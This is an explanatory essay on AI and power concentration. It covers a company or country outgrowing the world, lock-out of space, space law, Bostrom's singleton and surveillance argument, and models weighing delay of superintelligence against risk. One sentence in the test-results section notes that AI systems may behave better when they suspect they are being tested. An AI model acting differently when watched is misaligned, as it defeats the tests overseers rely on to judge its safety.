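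A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that secrets would stop leaking once AI replaced the staff who now know them. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of months or years could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This seems plausible for software but less convincing for goods that people can buy and take apart. Other countries would also have time to catch up if AI software began to improve more slowly while factories still took years to build.

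A bloc might also hesitate to cut others off because some of its own members could be cut off later. If 51 people out of 100 can cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would restrain a bloc united by an ideology, or a single country whose government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of self-copying machinery, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital that everyone else owns. It would have to do this before rivals caught up in AI, perhaps within nine months. But at one doubling a year, close to Binder's estimate for a robot economy, it would take nine years. Davidson thinks this outcome is unlikely but possible.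 The government would have many reasons to intervene, unless the company had already made the government dependent on its services.

### How space could make a lead permanent

A leader could make its advantage last by taking scarce resources, and nearly all the energy and material within reach is in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could use a temporary technological advantage to take unclaimed resources in the solar system.

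Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors shows how a head start could lead to lasting power. In their design, the collectors double in area about every seven months. If two countries build at that pace and one starts 21 months earlier, its swarm is eight times as large as the other's when the planet runs out, so it ends up with eight-ninths of the total. With a head start of four years, it ends up with about 99 per cent. On Earth the follower could catch up after growth stopped, but here Mercury's material would already be used up. The follower could look for material elsewhere, though the leader would have far more machines for getting there first.

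The example assumes that the follower lets this happen. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long-term future*, one reader thought that whoever first began a swarm around the Sun would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Another comment was about the difficulty of sending power and data between planets and the constant damage from radiation, neither of which obviously favours a single winner. A swarm near Mercury would also be useless for controlling Earth unless its owner could use some of its power here.

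### Whether one country could close the way to space

All these plans begin with rockets, and the United States dominates rocket launches. In Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)*, released in November 2026, Parrack and Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in service. The American lead comes mainly from SpaceX, which carries out more than five of every six American launches, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market"*.

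The forecast depends on Starship, which is still largely unproven. Foust (2026) points out in *Rolling their own* that when SpaceX first caught a Starship upper stage, it had not yet flown any of them twice. SpaceX is also retiring its older Falcon 9, and the competing Vulcan rocket failed in flight less than a day after the catch. Two satellite companies responded to the launch shortage by announcing their own rockets. A near-monopoly thus gives SpaceX's customers a strong reason to find alternatives.

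*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates the cost of excluding others from space. A leader could do this peacefully by filling the best orbits with data centres and occupying the best sites on the Moon. The paper calls this soft lock-out and finds it weak, because it would add $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's costs on a project of about $1 trillion, or 5 to 7 per cent, which a great power could easily pay.

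Hard lock-out means shooting rockets down. Interceptors in orbit would hit them during launch, when they are slow and their engines are easy to see. Stone and colleagues put the cost at $150 billion to $390 billion, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States is already pursuing a similar system to stop missiles, called Golden Dome, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to Brilliant Pebbles, a programme from the end of the Cold War that needed more satellites and launches than anyone could then manage. Cheaper rockets have since made those numbers less of an obstacle.

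Parrack and Davidson discussed how rivals could resist, including by jamming, hacking, using lasers on the ground and striking launch sites. Rivals could also launch more rockets at once than the interceptors could hit, because satellites in low orbit spend most of their time out of range of any one launch site. If each interceptor were in range for 1 per cent of the time (an invented figure), a thousand of them would keep only about ten in range, and a rival that launched thirty rockets together would get at least twenty into space. The leader would need another hundred interceptors for each extra rocket. But the rival would then have to protect the equipment it had launched, and keep supplying it unless the equipment could make its own spare parts.

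China might be able to break an American attempt to lock other countries out of space, or one day attempt its own. The Space Review's *Two futures on the Moon* describes leaked documents about a Chinese and Russian partnership to build weapons against SpaceX's Starlink satellites. CGSR (2025), a workshop summary from the security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that participants thought China was taking the lead in anti-satellite weapons.

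The risk of war on Earth is probably the greatest deterrent to shooting down another country's rockets. A country that can shoot down every rocket leaving China can also shoot down many Chinese nuclear missiles, so Beijing would have to treat the system as a threat to its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, even if Washington cared only about data centres. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. A later president could reverse that decision. *Freedom in outer space at risk*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, compares such systems with the gunboats that naval powers once used to coerce weaker states, often by their presence alone.

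Stone and colleagues give a 5 per cent chance that lock-out leads to a decisive advantage. They give an 85 per cent chance of a large lead that a well-funded rival could still overcome, and a 10 per cent chance that space merely reflects the balance of power on Earth. Most of the 85 per cent comes from growth in space itself, and lock-out adds a little. These are judgements about technology that does not exist, but a 5 per cent chance of permanent domination is serious, especially from a system that the United States may build for other reasons.

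### What space law permits

More than a hundred countries, including all the major space powers, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It forbids nations from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty or "by means of use or occupation". It also bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from the Moon. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so the rules reach private companies too.

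The treaty leaves three large gaps. Its ban on weapons in orbit does not cover conventional ones, so it would not stop anyone from stationing interceptors there. The treaty also doesn't settle who owns material that somebody has dug up. An American law of 2015 lets citizens keep what they extract, and a few other countries have passed similar laws. A 1979 agreement would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China did not ratify it. Any country may leave the treaty by giving a year's notice, and the Hoover Institution notes that the treaty has no means of enforcement.

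The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, are political commitments and not binding law. The signatories, now more than fifty, agree that extracting space resources does not in itself amount to appropriating territory. They also agree to announce temporary "safety zones" around their operations, in which others should avoid interfering. China and Russia have not signed, and plan their own research station at the Moon's south pole by 2035.

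Fishing in international waters works similarly, since nobody owns the sea but a crew owns its catch. The comparison is reasonable for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but not for a whole planet. On the Accords' reading, a country that could never own Mercury could perhaps still come to own every tonne of it, one load at a time. Safety zones cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The Moon's south pole has few ridges that get nearly constant sunlight, and a country that kept equipment on the best one permanently would have most of the benefits of owning it. The Hoover Institution expects the first country with a lasting presence to have outsized power over the rules, and concludes that the United States should hurry, though China could conclude the same for itself.

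### The case for delaying claims

Countries could instead agree not to let anyone take large resources in space until they have settled how to share them. They could still send telescopes and scientists and set up small mines, but they could not dismantle planets or launch missions to other stars without broad international consent. A ten-year delay would matter very little for journeys that take centuries or longer, while a bad division of the solar system might be permanent.

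An agreement should also be easier to reach before anyone knows who will win, because a government that thinks it has a fair chance of coming second has reason to want a decent share for the runner-up. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that countries may find it easiest to agree on questions that are not yet urgent, such as settling beyond the solar system.

The rules need not be permanent either. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that powerful new institutions expire unless their members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Countries began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and those took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

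Intelsat's members were only sharing a telephone network, though, and a country that cheated on an agreement about Mercury would have much more to gain. On the figures above, a country that secretly started 21 months early could end up with eight-ninths of the swarm. Others would probably notice, because rocket launches are hard to hide, but they would need some way to stop it. Delay also has a drawback within the solar system, because the same resources could let heavy industry leave Earth before its waste heat became a problem. A limit on the share that anyone may take might be better than a ban, because a country that could legally start building would have less to gain from breaking the agreement.

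### An authority strong enough to prevent catastrophe

Someone has to enforce any such limit. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and effectively control the major features of its territory. It could be a world democracy or an AI rather than a dictator, and it could leave most matters to local governments. A singleton is attractive because it could solve problems that separate countries fail to solve. It could forbid an arms race, cap waste heat or divide up Mercury without anyone having to trust a rival's promise.

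Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a more urgent reason to want one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white, meaning useful, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that before physicists worked it out. If people could have made them from household goods, cities might not have survived.

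Ordinary policing would not be enough against such a technology. Suppose a billion people could use it and one in ten million of them tried in a given year. Police who stopped 99 per cent of those hundred attempts would still miss one every year. To limit successes to one every thousand years, they would have to stop all but one in 100,000 attempts. Bostrom argues that the world would need both extremely effective preventive policing and a global authority able to make every country cooperate. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI would watch for signs of a forbidden weapon, since it could monitor eight billion people far more closely than human police could.

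Bostrom presents this as one consideration, not a plan. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes him as saying that the strength of the case is roughly proportional to the chance that the world is vulnerable in this way. The comment adds that he would accept that surveillance and totalitarianism are themselves enormous risks. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Engineered pandemics are a reason to disagree with him about this trend, but vaccines, filters and better ventilation could make a plague less deadly without surveillance of people's homes.

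A system that can find every secret laboratory can be used to find dissidents too. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* discusses Bostrom's proposal, and "turnkey" in its title refers to the danger that a well-meaning government would build such a system and a later ruler could use it for repression without having to build anything. If one authority governed the world, a coup by any route would also bring far more power. There would be no foreign country to shelter exiles, provide an example of better government or defeat the tyrant in a war.

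If a world authority had a 2 per cent chance each century of falling to a tyrant whom nobody could remove, the chance over ten centuries would be about 18 per cent. Such an authority would still be worth having if dangers other than AI carried a risk of roughly 7 per cent a century, as Ord estimates, and it prevented most of that risk. But if the risk were 0.09 per cent, as the superforecasters estimate, the chance of tyranny would be more than twenty times the risk the authority could prevent.

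An international authority with limited powers might avoid the worst dangers of both a strong world government and no world authority at all. It could inspect laboratories, data centres and launch sites but have no army, and leave its members to punish violations together. Its powers could expire unless the members renewed them. Such a body could probably stop a small group from building a plague, but it might fail against a great power determined to cheat. Giving it enough force to stop a great power would also enable it to keep its powers after they were due to expire.

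## Deciding when: models that weigh delay against risk

Anyone able to slow down or speed up AI could delay superintelligence until it is safer to build, and accept the risks of living without it in the meantime. Several people have tried to calculate how long the delay should be. Their answers range from no delay to more than a century, largely because they disagree about whose lives should count.

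### What a delay costs future people

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) first estimated how many possible lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people who lived for about a century, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would rise to roughly 10^29 lives a second, based on Bostrom's assumptions that one star could power 10^42 calculations a second and that a brain needs about 10^17.

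Bostrom took these numbers as a reason for caution, although they seem to favour haste. Suppose the future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Starting ten million years late would lose 1 per cent of its value, and raising the chance of never starting by one percentage point would lose the same amount in expectation. Bostrom therefore thought cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

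The argument depends on humanity having a very long future. At a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity could expect only four more centuries, and ten years would be 2.5 per cent of that time.

It also needs the impersonal view, which is that possible future people's lives count in deciding what to do. On the person-affecting view, a decision matters only for how it affects people who already exist or will exist regardless of the decision, so a child who is never conceived has lost nothing, because no one exists to bear the loss. This view leaves out almost everyone in the distant future, since any large decision affects which couples meet and when they conceive, and therefore who comes to exist.

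Both views have uncomfortable consequences. The person-affecting view implies that there is little wrong with a happy generation deciding to be the last. The impersonal view can imply that people should give up nearly everything for a tiny improvement in the odds for people who may never live.

Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. On that view, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But if people alive now had some chance of living for an extremely long time, they would have strong reasons both to avoid extinction and to hurry, because anyone who died too soon would miss that chance. He didn't try to weigh these reasons against each other until much later.

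### A formula for the best moment

The simplest model considers only whether humanity survives. Let h be the background risk each year, P the risk of catastrophe if somebody launches superintelligence now, and r the rate at which safety work reduces P. If the launch happens after t years, then

chance of getting through = e^(−ht) × (1 − P)

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Waiting slightly longer shrinks the first factor at the rate h. It also lowers P, which raises the second factor at the rate rP/(1 − P). The best moment comes when the two rates are equal:

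rP/(1 − P) = h, which gives P = h/(h + r)

While P is higher than this, it is better to wait. Binder worked out a similar model in 2021. Suppose P is 20 per cent today and safety work reduces it by 5 per cent of its current level each year.

| Background risk per year | Launch when P reaches | Best wait | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 46 years | 94% |
| 1% | 17% | under 4 years | 80.3% |
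| 2.5% | 33% | none | 80% |

Launching today would give an 80 per cent chance in every row. Waiting is very valuable at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year but makes little difference at 1 per cent. Ord's estimate for dangers other than AI implies a wait of about 53 years, and the superforecasters' figures imply about 135.

The 2.5 per cent in the last row (one in forty) is the constant yearly chance of death that would give a person 40 more years on average, about what people alive today can expect. (The actual death rate is under 1 per cent a year, because most people are still far from old age.) A risk that is far too high for humanity could therefore be worth taking for somebody who cared only about living to see the result. A safety improvement could even lead such a person to launch too early for humanity's good. Suppose a ruler who thinks this way controls a system with a 40 per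 cent risk. He would wait, because his threshold is 33 per cent. If other people then gave him a safety technique that cut the risk to 30 per cent, he would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait another half-century.

The model assumes that a successful launch ends background risk for good. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defends this assumption on the ground that an aligned superintelligence would be no danger itself and could remove every other danger. But an AI that obeyed its owners could still help them fight a war. If a yearly risk of k remains after the launch, the best moment comes when

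P = (h − k)/(h − k + r)

Only the reduction in background risk counts. If the launch cut that risk from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, the best wait would rise from under 4 years to about 16. If the launch left background risk unchanged, P would have to fall to zero before the launch.

The value of r is a guess too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that superintelligence launched in 2022 would have carried a 50 per cent risk, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. Ord's figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters add up to about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much danger as it adds.

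The best argument for haste is therefore that other new technologies, especially synthetic biology, may soon become more dangerous than all of these. Such dangers depend less on how many years pass than on which invention comes first, which a constant h can't represent. If a terrible weapon is twenty years away, waiting fifteen years for superintelligence might do little harm, but waiting twenty-five might be catastrophic.

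The model also treats every launch without a catastrophe as equally good. If P includes the chance that somebody uses obedient AI to become a permanent dictator, alignment research alone won't reduce that part of P.

### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the person-affecting view to work out when to launch superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a major advance in medicine, everyone now alive will eventually die. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery rather than Russian roulette.

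His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that superintelligence could cure ageing, so that everyone had the same yearly chance of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That chance is about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it lengthens the average life when

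(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If people could expect 60 years after the launch, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. The calculation also assumes that everybody gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred got it and the rest lived as before, the average would be about 54 years and the threshold 25 per cent, although the other 99 would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

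In a footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the share of the population that the launch is expected to kill. One reader gave the example of somebody who could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent today. The average is 42 years per person, so the deal is worthwhile by this calculation, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. The reader added that a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 3 per cent who survive the deal could at least have children.

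Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The calculation covers only life expectancy, and his later models add factors that it ignores. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the reader's deal would give some people vastly longer lives than others. These are good reasons to think the deal is worse than the calculation implies, but they do little to justify the gamble of launching a superintelligence, which is also something that particular people would do to everyone else.

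### How long existing people should wait

When waiting makes the launch safer, the best moment on the person-affecting view comes when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly chance of death that the model assumes before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the chance it assumes afterwards (1/1,400). This is close to the earlier formula with a background risk of 2.5 per cent. Bostrom's model gives these waits:

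| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | By 5% | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress can both favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, and if it is very fast, the safety work is soon done. Waiting many years makes sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is between these extremes.

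The middle case, a 50 per cent risk that falls by 5 per cent of its level each year, shows how much the other assumptions matter.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after launch, and every year counts equally | 9 years | 32% |
| The same, but future years are discounted at 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
| Discounted, and life after launch is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
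| Discounted and twice as good, but each extra year adds less than the one before | 9 years | 31% |
| 60 years of life after launch, and every year counts equally | 30 years | 11% |
| Only humanity's survival counts, with a background risk of 0.1% a year | 64 years | 2% |

Discounting at 3 per cent means that a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. Discounting makes people more cautious about the launch because most of what they stand to gain lies centuries away, while an early death would take away years that count almost fully. The prospect of a better life after the launch makes them less cautious, but only up to a point, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

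Whether ageing can be cured and which of the two ethical views one holds each matter more than any of these adjustments. The last row uses the formula for humanity's survival. Under that formula, someone who accepted all the same facts about AI would wait seven times as long as in the first row and take a sixteenth of the risk.

Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. Another reader of the paper considered what would happen if existing people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the first row, the best launch date gives an average of 774 years of life. Accepting 696 instead, a modest sacrifice, would allow a wait of about 22 years and halve the risk, to 16 per cent.

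### Fast to the harbour, then a pause

Bostrom then drops two assumptions of the earlier models, that safety improves at a steady rate and that somebody could launch superintelligence today. Before the system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under safeguards and use it to help with the research. He expects safety to improve very rapidly for some weeks or months after that, fast for about another year, and then more slowly as the easier problems run out.

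In Bostrom's model, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people if it removes more than about two percentage points of risk, because their assumed chance of dying that year is one in forty. In an invented example, the finished system starts with a 20 per cent risk. Three months of work bring this down to 10 per cent, another year brings it to 6 per cent, and after that it falls by only 0.3 points a year. The best pause would then last 15 months. People might also gain by getting to the finished system sooner, since a year of research once it exists is worth much more than a year of research now. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the finished system quickly and then pause before using it.

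He would also let the length of the pause depend on test results. In his model, a system with an 80 per cent risk fails a test 80 per cent of the time, while one with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, one pass would raise the chance that the system was the safer one to 82 per cent. But a pass does little to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, a difference on which humanity's survival might depend. It would raise the chance that the system was the safer one only from 50 to 53 per cent. The tests in the model also can't be fooled, whereas real AI systems may behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

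The practical weakness of this advice is that it asks people to hurry now and stop later, when rivals may be months behind and the rewards for launching are greatest. If they hurry but don't stop, they reach the dangerous moment sooner and with less preparation. Bostrom accepts that nobody controls the date and lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes. Those are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they also make it risky to rush ahead on the assumption that a good pause will follow.

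Medicine could also change the timing. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would expose them to no more risk of death than a wait of under ten years does now. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on his 2014 book, similarly argues that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, people who hold the person-affecting view should start to fear extinction again, because they have much more to lose. Readers of the 2026 paper complained that it never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious omission, since the case for hurrying assumes that existing people have no other good way to live much longer. The new treatments might come from AI much weaker than superintelligence.

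### Young patients, old patients and consent

An average also hides disagreements between people. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its level each year, the same formula implies that somebody with ten years to live should want the launch today, while somebody with sixty should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom notes that the sick, the poor and the miserable also have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst-off usually favours an earlier date.

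If life beyond about seventy added little value, there would be reason to develop superintelligence later, because old people would already have had their share of life and the young would be risking theirs. Bostrom rejects this idea, arguing that people may think seventy years is enough because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

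The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper reckless. He accepts that aligned superintelligence could greatly extend life but objects that the models count little else. He thinks most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves, and would find it absurd to be offered a thousand years at a 20 per cent, or even 1 per cent, risk of killing everyone. Bostrom says he is examining only one ethical view, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while policymakers act on it.

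Bostrom replied to similar criticism online that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it worth knowing what each part implies. He had already written several papers from the impersonal view, and he pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. That is a fair defence of studying the question, but the comparison with surgery is much easier to remember than the assumptions behind it, and people will probably repeat it without them.

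Häggström's best objection is about consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and Häggström thinks the builders of superintelligence should likewise have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's people. If a healthy majority voted to wait thirty years, it would be deciding for people who will be dead in five. But those people would at least have had a say, which they don't have when a company picks the date.

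### How much risk is greater wealth worth?

People also hope that AI will make them richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much risk of extinction this could justify. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

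value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10 ÷ 1 = 10. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so the left-hand side is about 6. The left-hand side rises as people get richer and extra purchases matter less to them. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

How soon that happens depends again on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption adds less to well-being. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right-hand side is only 5, and they should never start.

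With γ at 2, well-being has a ceiling. If death counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would add only a sixth. Jones's second model applies this to a single gamble with the following maximum risks:

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
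| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner took from macroeconomics, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 17 per cent in exchange for infinite consumption. Nobody has observed people that rich, so the choice of γ is partly a guess about whether they would still benefit from consuming more.

Longer life does not run into this ceiling. It and the risk of death both change how long people can expect to live, so one can directly offset the other. This is why doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises the acceptable risk so much when γ is 2 or 3. Jones's and Bostrom's models therefore both imply that the person-affecting case for taking large risks depends mainly on medicine. Cheap energy and fast growth would be enough only if people continued to value extra wealth highly.

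Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the extinction risk that is acceptable in Jones's model. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because an endless future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in one of his examples, because every later generation would live longer too. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones's model offers only a choice between using AI now and never using it. If people could wait fifty years for a safer version, later generations would get the longer lives anyway. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and safety research. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would reject.

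*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers spending on safety research. American officials value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. The right amount to spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. Using his central guesses, Jones calculates that it is about 16 per cent of national output a year for a decade. In most of the cases he tried, it was at least 1 per cent, even with no weight on future generations.

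Spending of this kind would make the choice of date less painful. In the simplest timing model, with a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, doubling the rate of safety progress from 5 to 10 per cent shortens the best wait from 46 years to 30 and raises the chance of survival from 94 to 96 per cent. Existing people would get the benefits sooner, and future people would be more likely to exist.

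## Comparing the long-run outcomes

The simplest timing models include only two outcomes, survival and catastrophe. But people could survive in a free society that spreads through the galaxy, or under a dictator whom nobody can ever remove. Anyone deciding how much risk to accept for superintelligence also has to consider what kind of future it would bring and how much that future would be worth.

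### Five possible outcomes

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts possible futures into four classes. Civilisation may stay broadly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change course because of a radical new technology, or expand beyond Earth. Fourteen people wrote the paper, including Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked out how a civilisation could reach other galaxies, and Torres, who opposes such plans.

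The classes overlap, since a new technology could cause a catastrophe or open the way to the stars. They also leave open who is in charge. An empire that enslaved a million planets would belong in the same class as a million free planets. Even the word "human" is loose here, because Baum and colleagues include any civilisation that descends from present humanity, even one led by robots that people built. The dispute over superintelligence needs finer distinctions, and five outcomes cover most of it:

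1. Humanity goes extinct and leaves no successors.
2. AI runs the future and there are no humans.
3. An autocracy rules permanently, on Earth or beyond it.
4. A stable civilisation stays on Earth.
5. A plural civilisation, made up of many independent societies, spreads through space.

The fourth outcome cannot last forever, because the Sun will eventually make Earth too hot for life. But unlike an extinct civilisation, a stable one could still decide to expand into space later.

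### MacAskill's model

The philosopher William MacAskill offers a simple way to compare futures in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025):

value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

Surviving means getting through this century without extinction, permanent disempowerment or anything else that leaves the future worth almost nothing. The second factor runs from 0, for extinction, to 1, for the best future humanity could feasibly reach. A future scores 0.1 if it is as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of that best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

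MacAskill's own view is close to a chance of survival above 80 per cent and a second factor below 10 per cent. With 80 and 10 as round figures, the model gives these results:

| Change | Calculation | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The future if we survive becomes twice as good | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| The future if we survive becomes the best feasible one | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |

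Eliminating the danger to survival would add 0.02 to the expected value of the future, while perfecting the future that follows survival would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of that future from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best possible would add as much as eliminating the danger.

This result depends on survival being fairly likely. Somebody as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might put the chance of surviving superintelligence at 5 per cent. If the second factor, the quality of the future, is still 10 per cent, certain survival would add 0.095 and a perfect future only 0.045. Perfecting the future adds more than guaranteeing survival whenever the first factor is larger than the second.

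The quality of the future may be hard to improve even if there is more room to improve it. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* presents a guess that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times harder. MacAskill considers this difficulty the strongest objection to his argument and concludes only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority.

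The two factors may also depend on each other. In an example from the same paper, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of the best, while a badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. These average to the same 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent value as before. But if somebody stops a catastrophe that was about to happen, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run, and the rescued future is worth only 1.9 per cent on average, about a fifth of what the simple model implies.

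Superintelligence could make humanity more likely to survive and still lower the expected value of the future. As an invented example, suppose it prevented wars and plagues, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 95 per cent, but also concentrated power, lowering the value of the future if humanity survives from 10 to 8 per cent of the best possible. The expected value, which is the product of these two factors, would fall slightly, from 8 to 7.6 per cent. If superintelligence gave everyone better advice without concentrating power, both factors might rise.

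### Why a very good future may be a narrow target

The comparison depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which seems very low for a world that has avoided every catastrophe. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend it in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all free and very happy, on an Earth that has become a natural paradise. They argue that even this future could fall far short of the best one, perhaps without anyone in it noticing.

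People have often failed to notice terrible wrongs. Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people cruelly, and often even the victims did not see that this was wrong. Today people keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year. Future societies could make similar mistakes about digital minds. They might own conscious programs as people now own software, or give them equal votes and soon be outnumbered by them. They might fill planets with machines that feel only bliss, which would be very good if only pleasant experience matters, but an enormous waste if friendship and knowledge matter too.

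A single flaw can also spoil an otherwise excellent future, just as severe depression can spoil a life that is going well in every other way. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by treating a future's value as the product of several independent factors, each scored from 0 to 1. With five factors, a future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 0.1, although its average score is 0.82. If all five scores are uniformly random, the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and fewer than one future in a thousand is worth more than half the maximum.

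This result depends mostly on multiplying the five scores. If the value of a future were their average instead, half of all futures would be worth more than half of the maximum. Multiplying seems right for some flaws, since a prosperous world in which nobody is conscious may be worth nothing. But it seems too harsh for others, since a happy and free civilisation with little variety would have lost some value, but surely not almost all of it.

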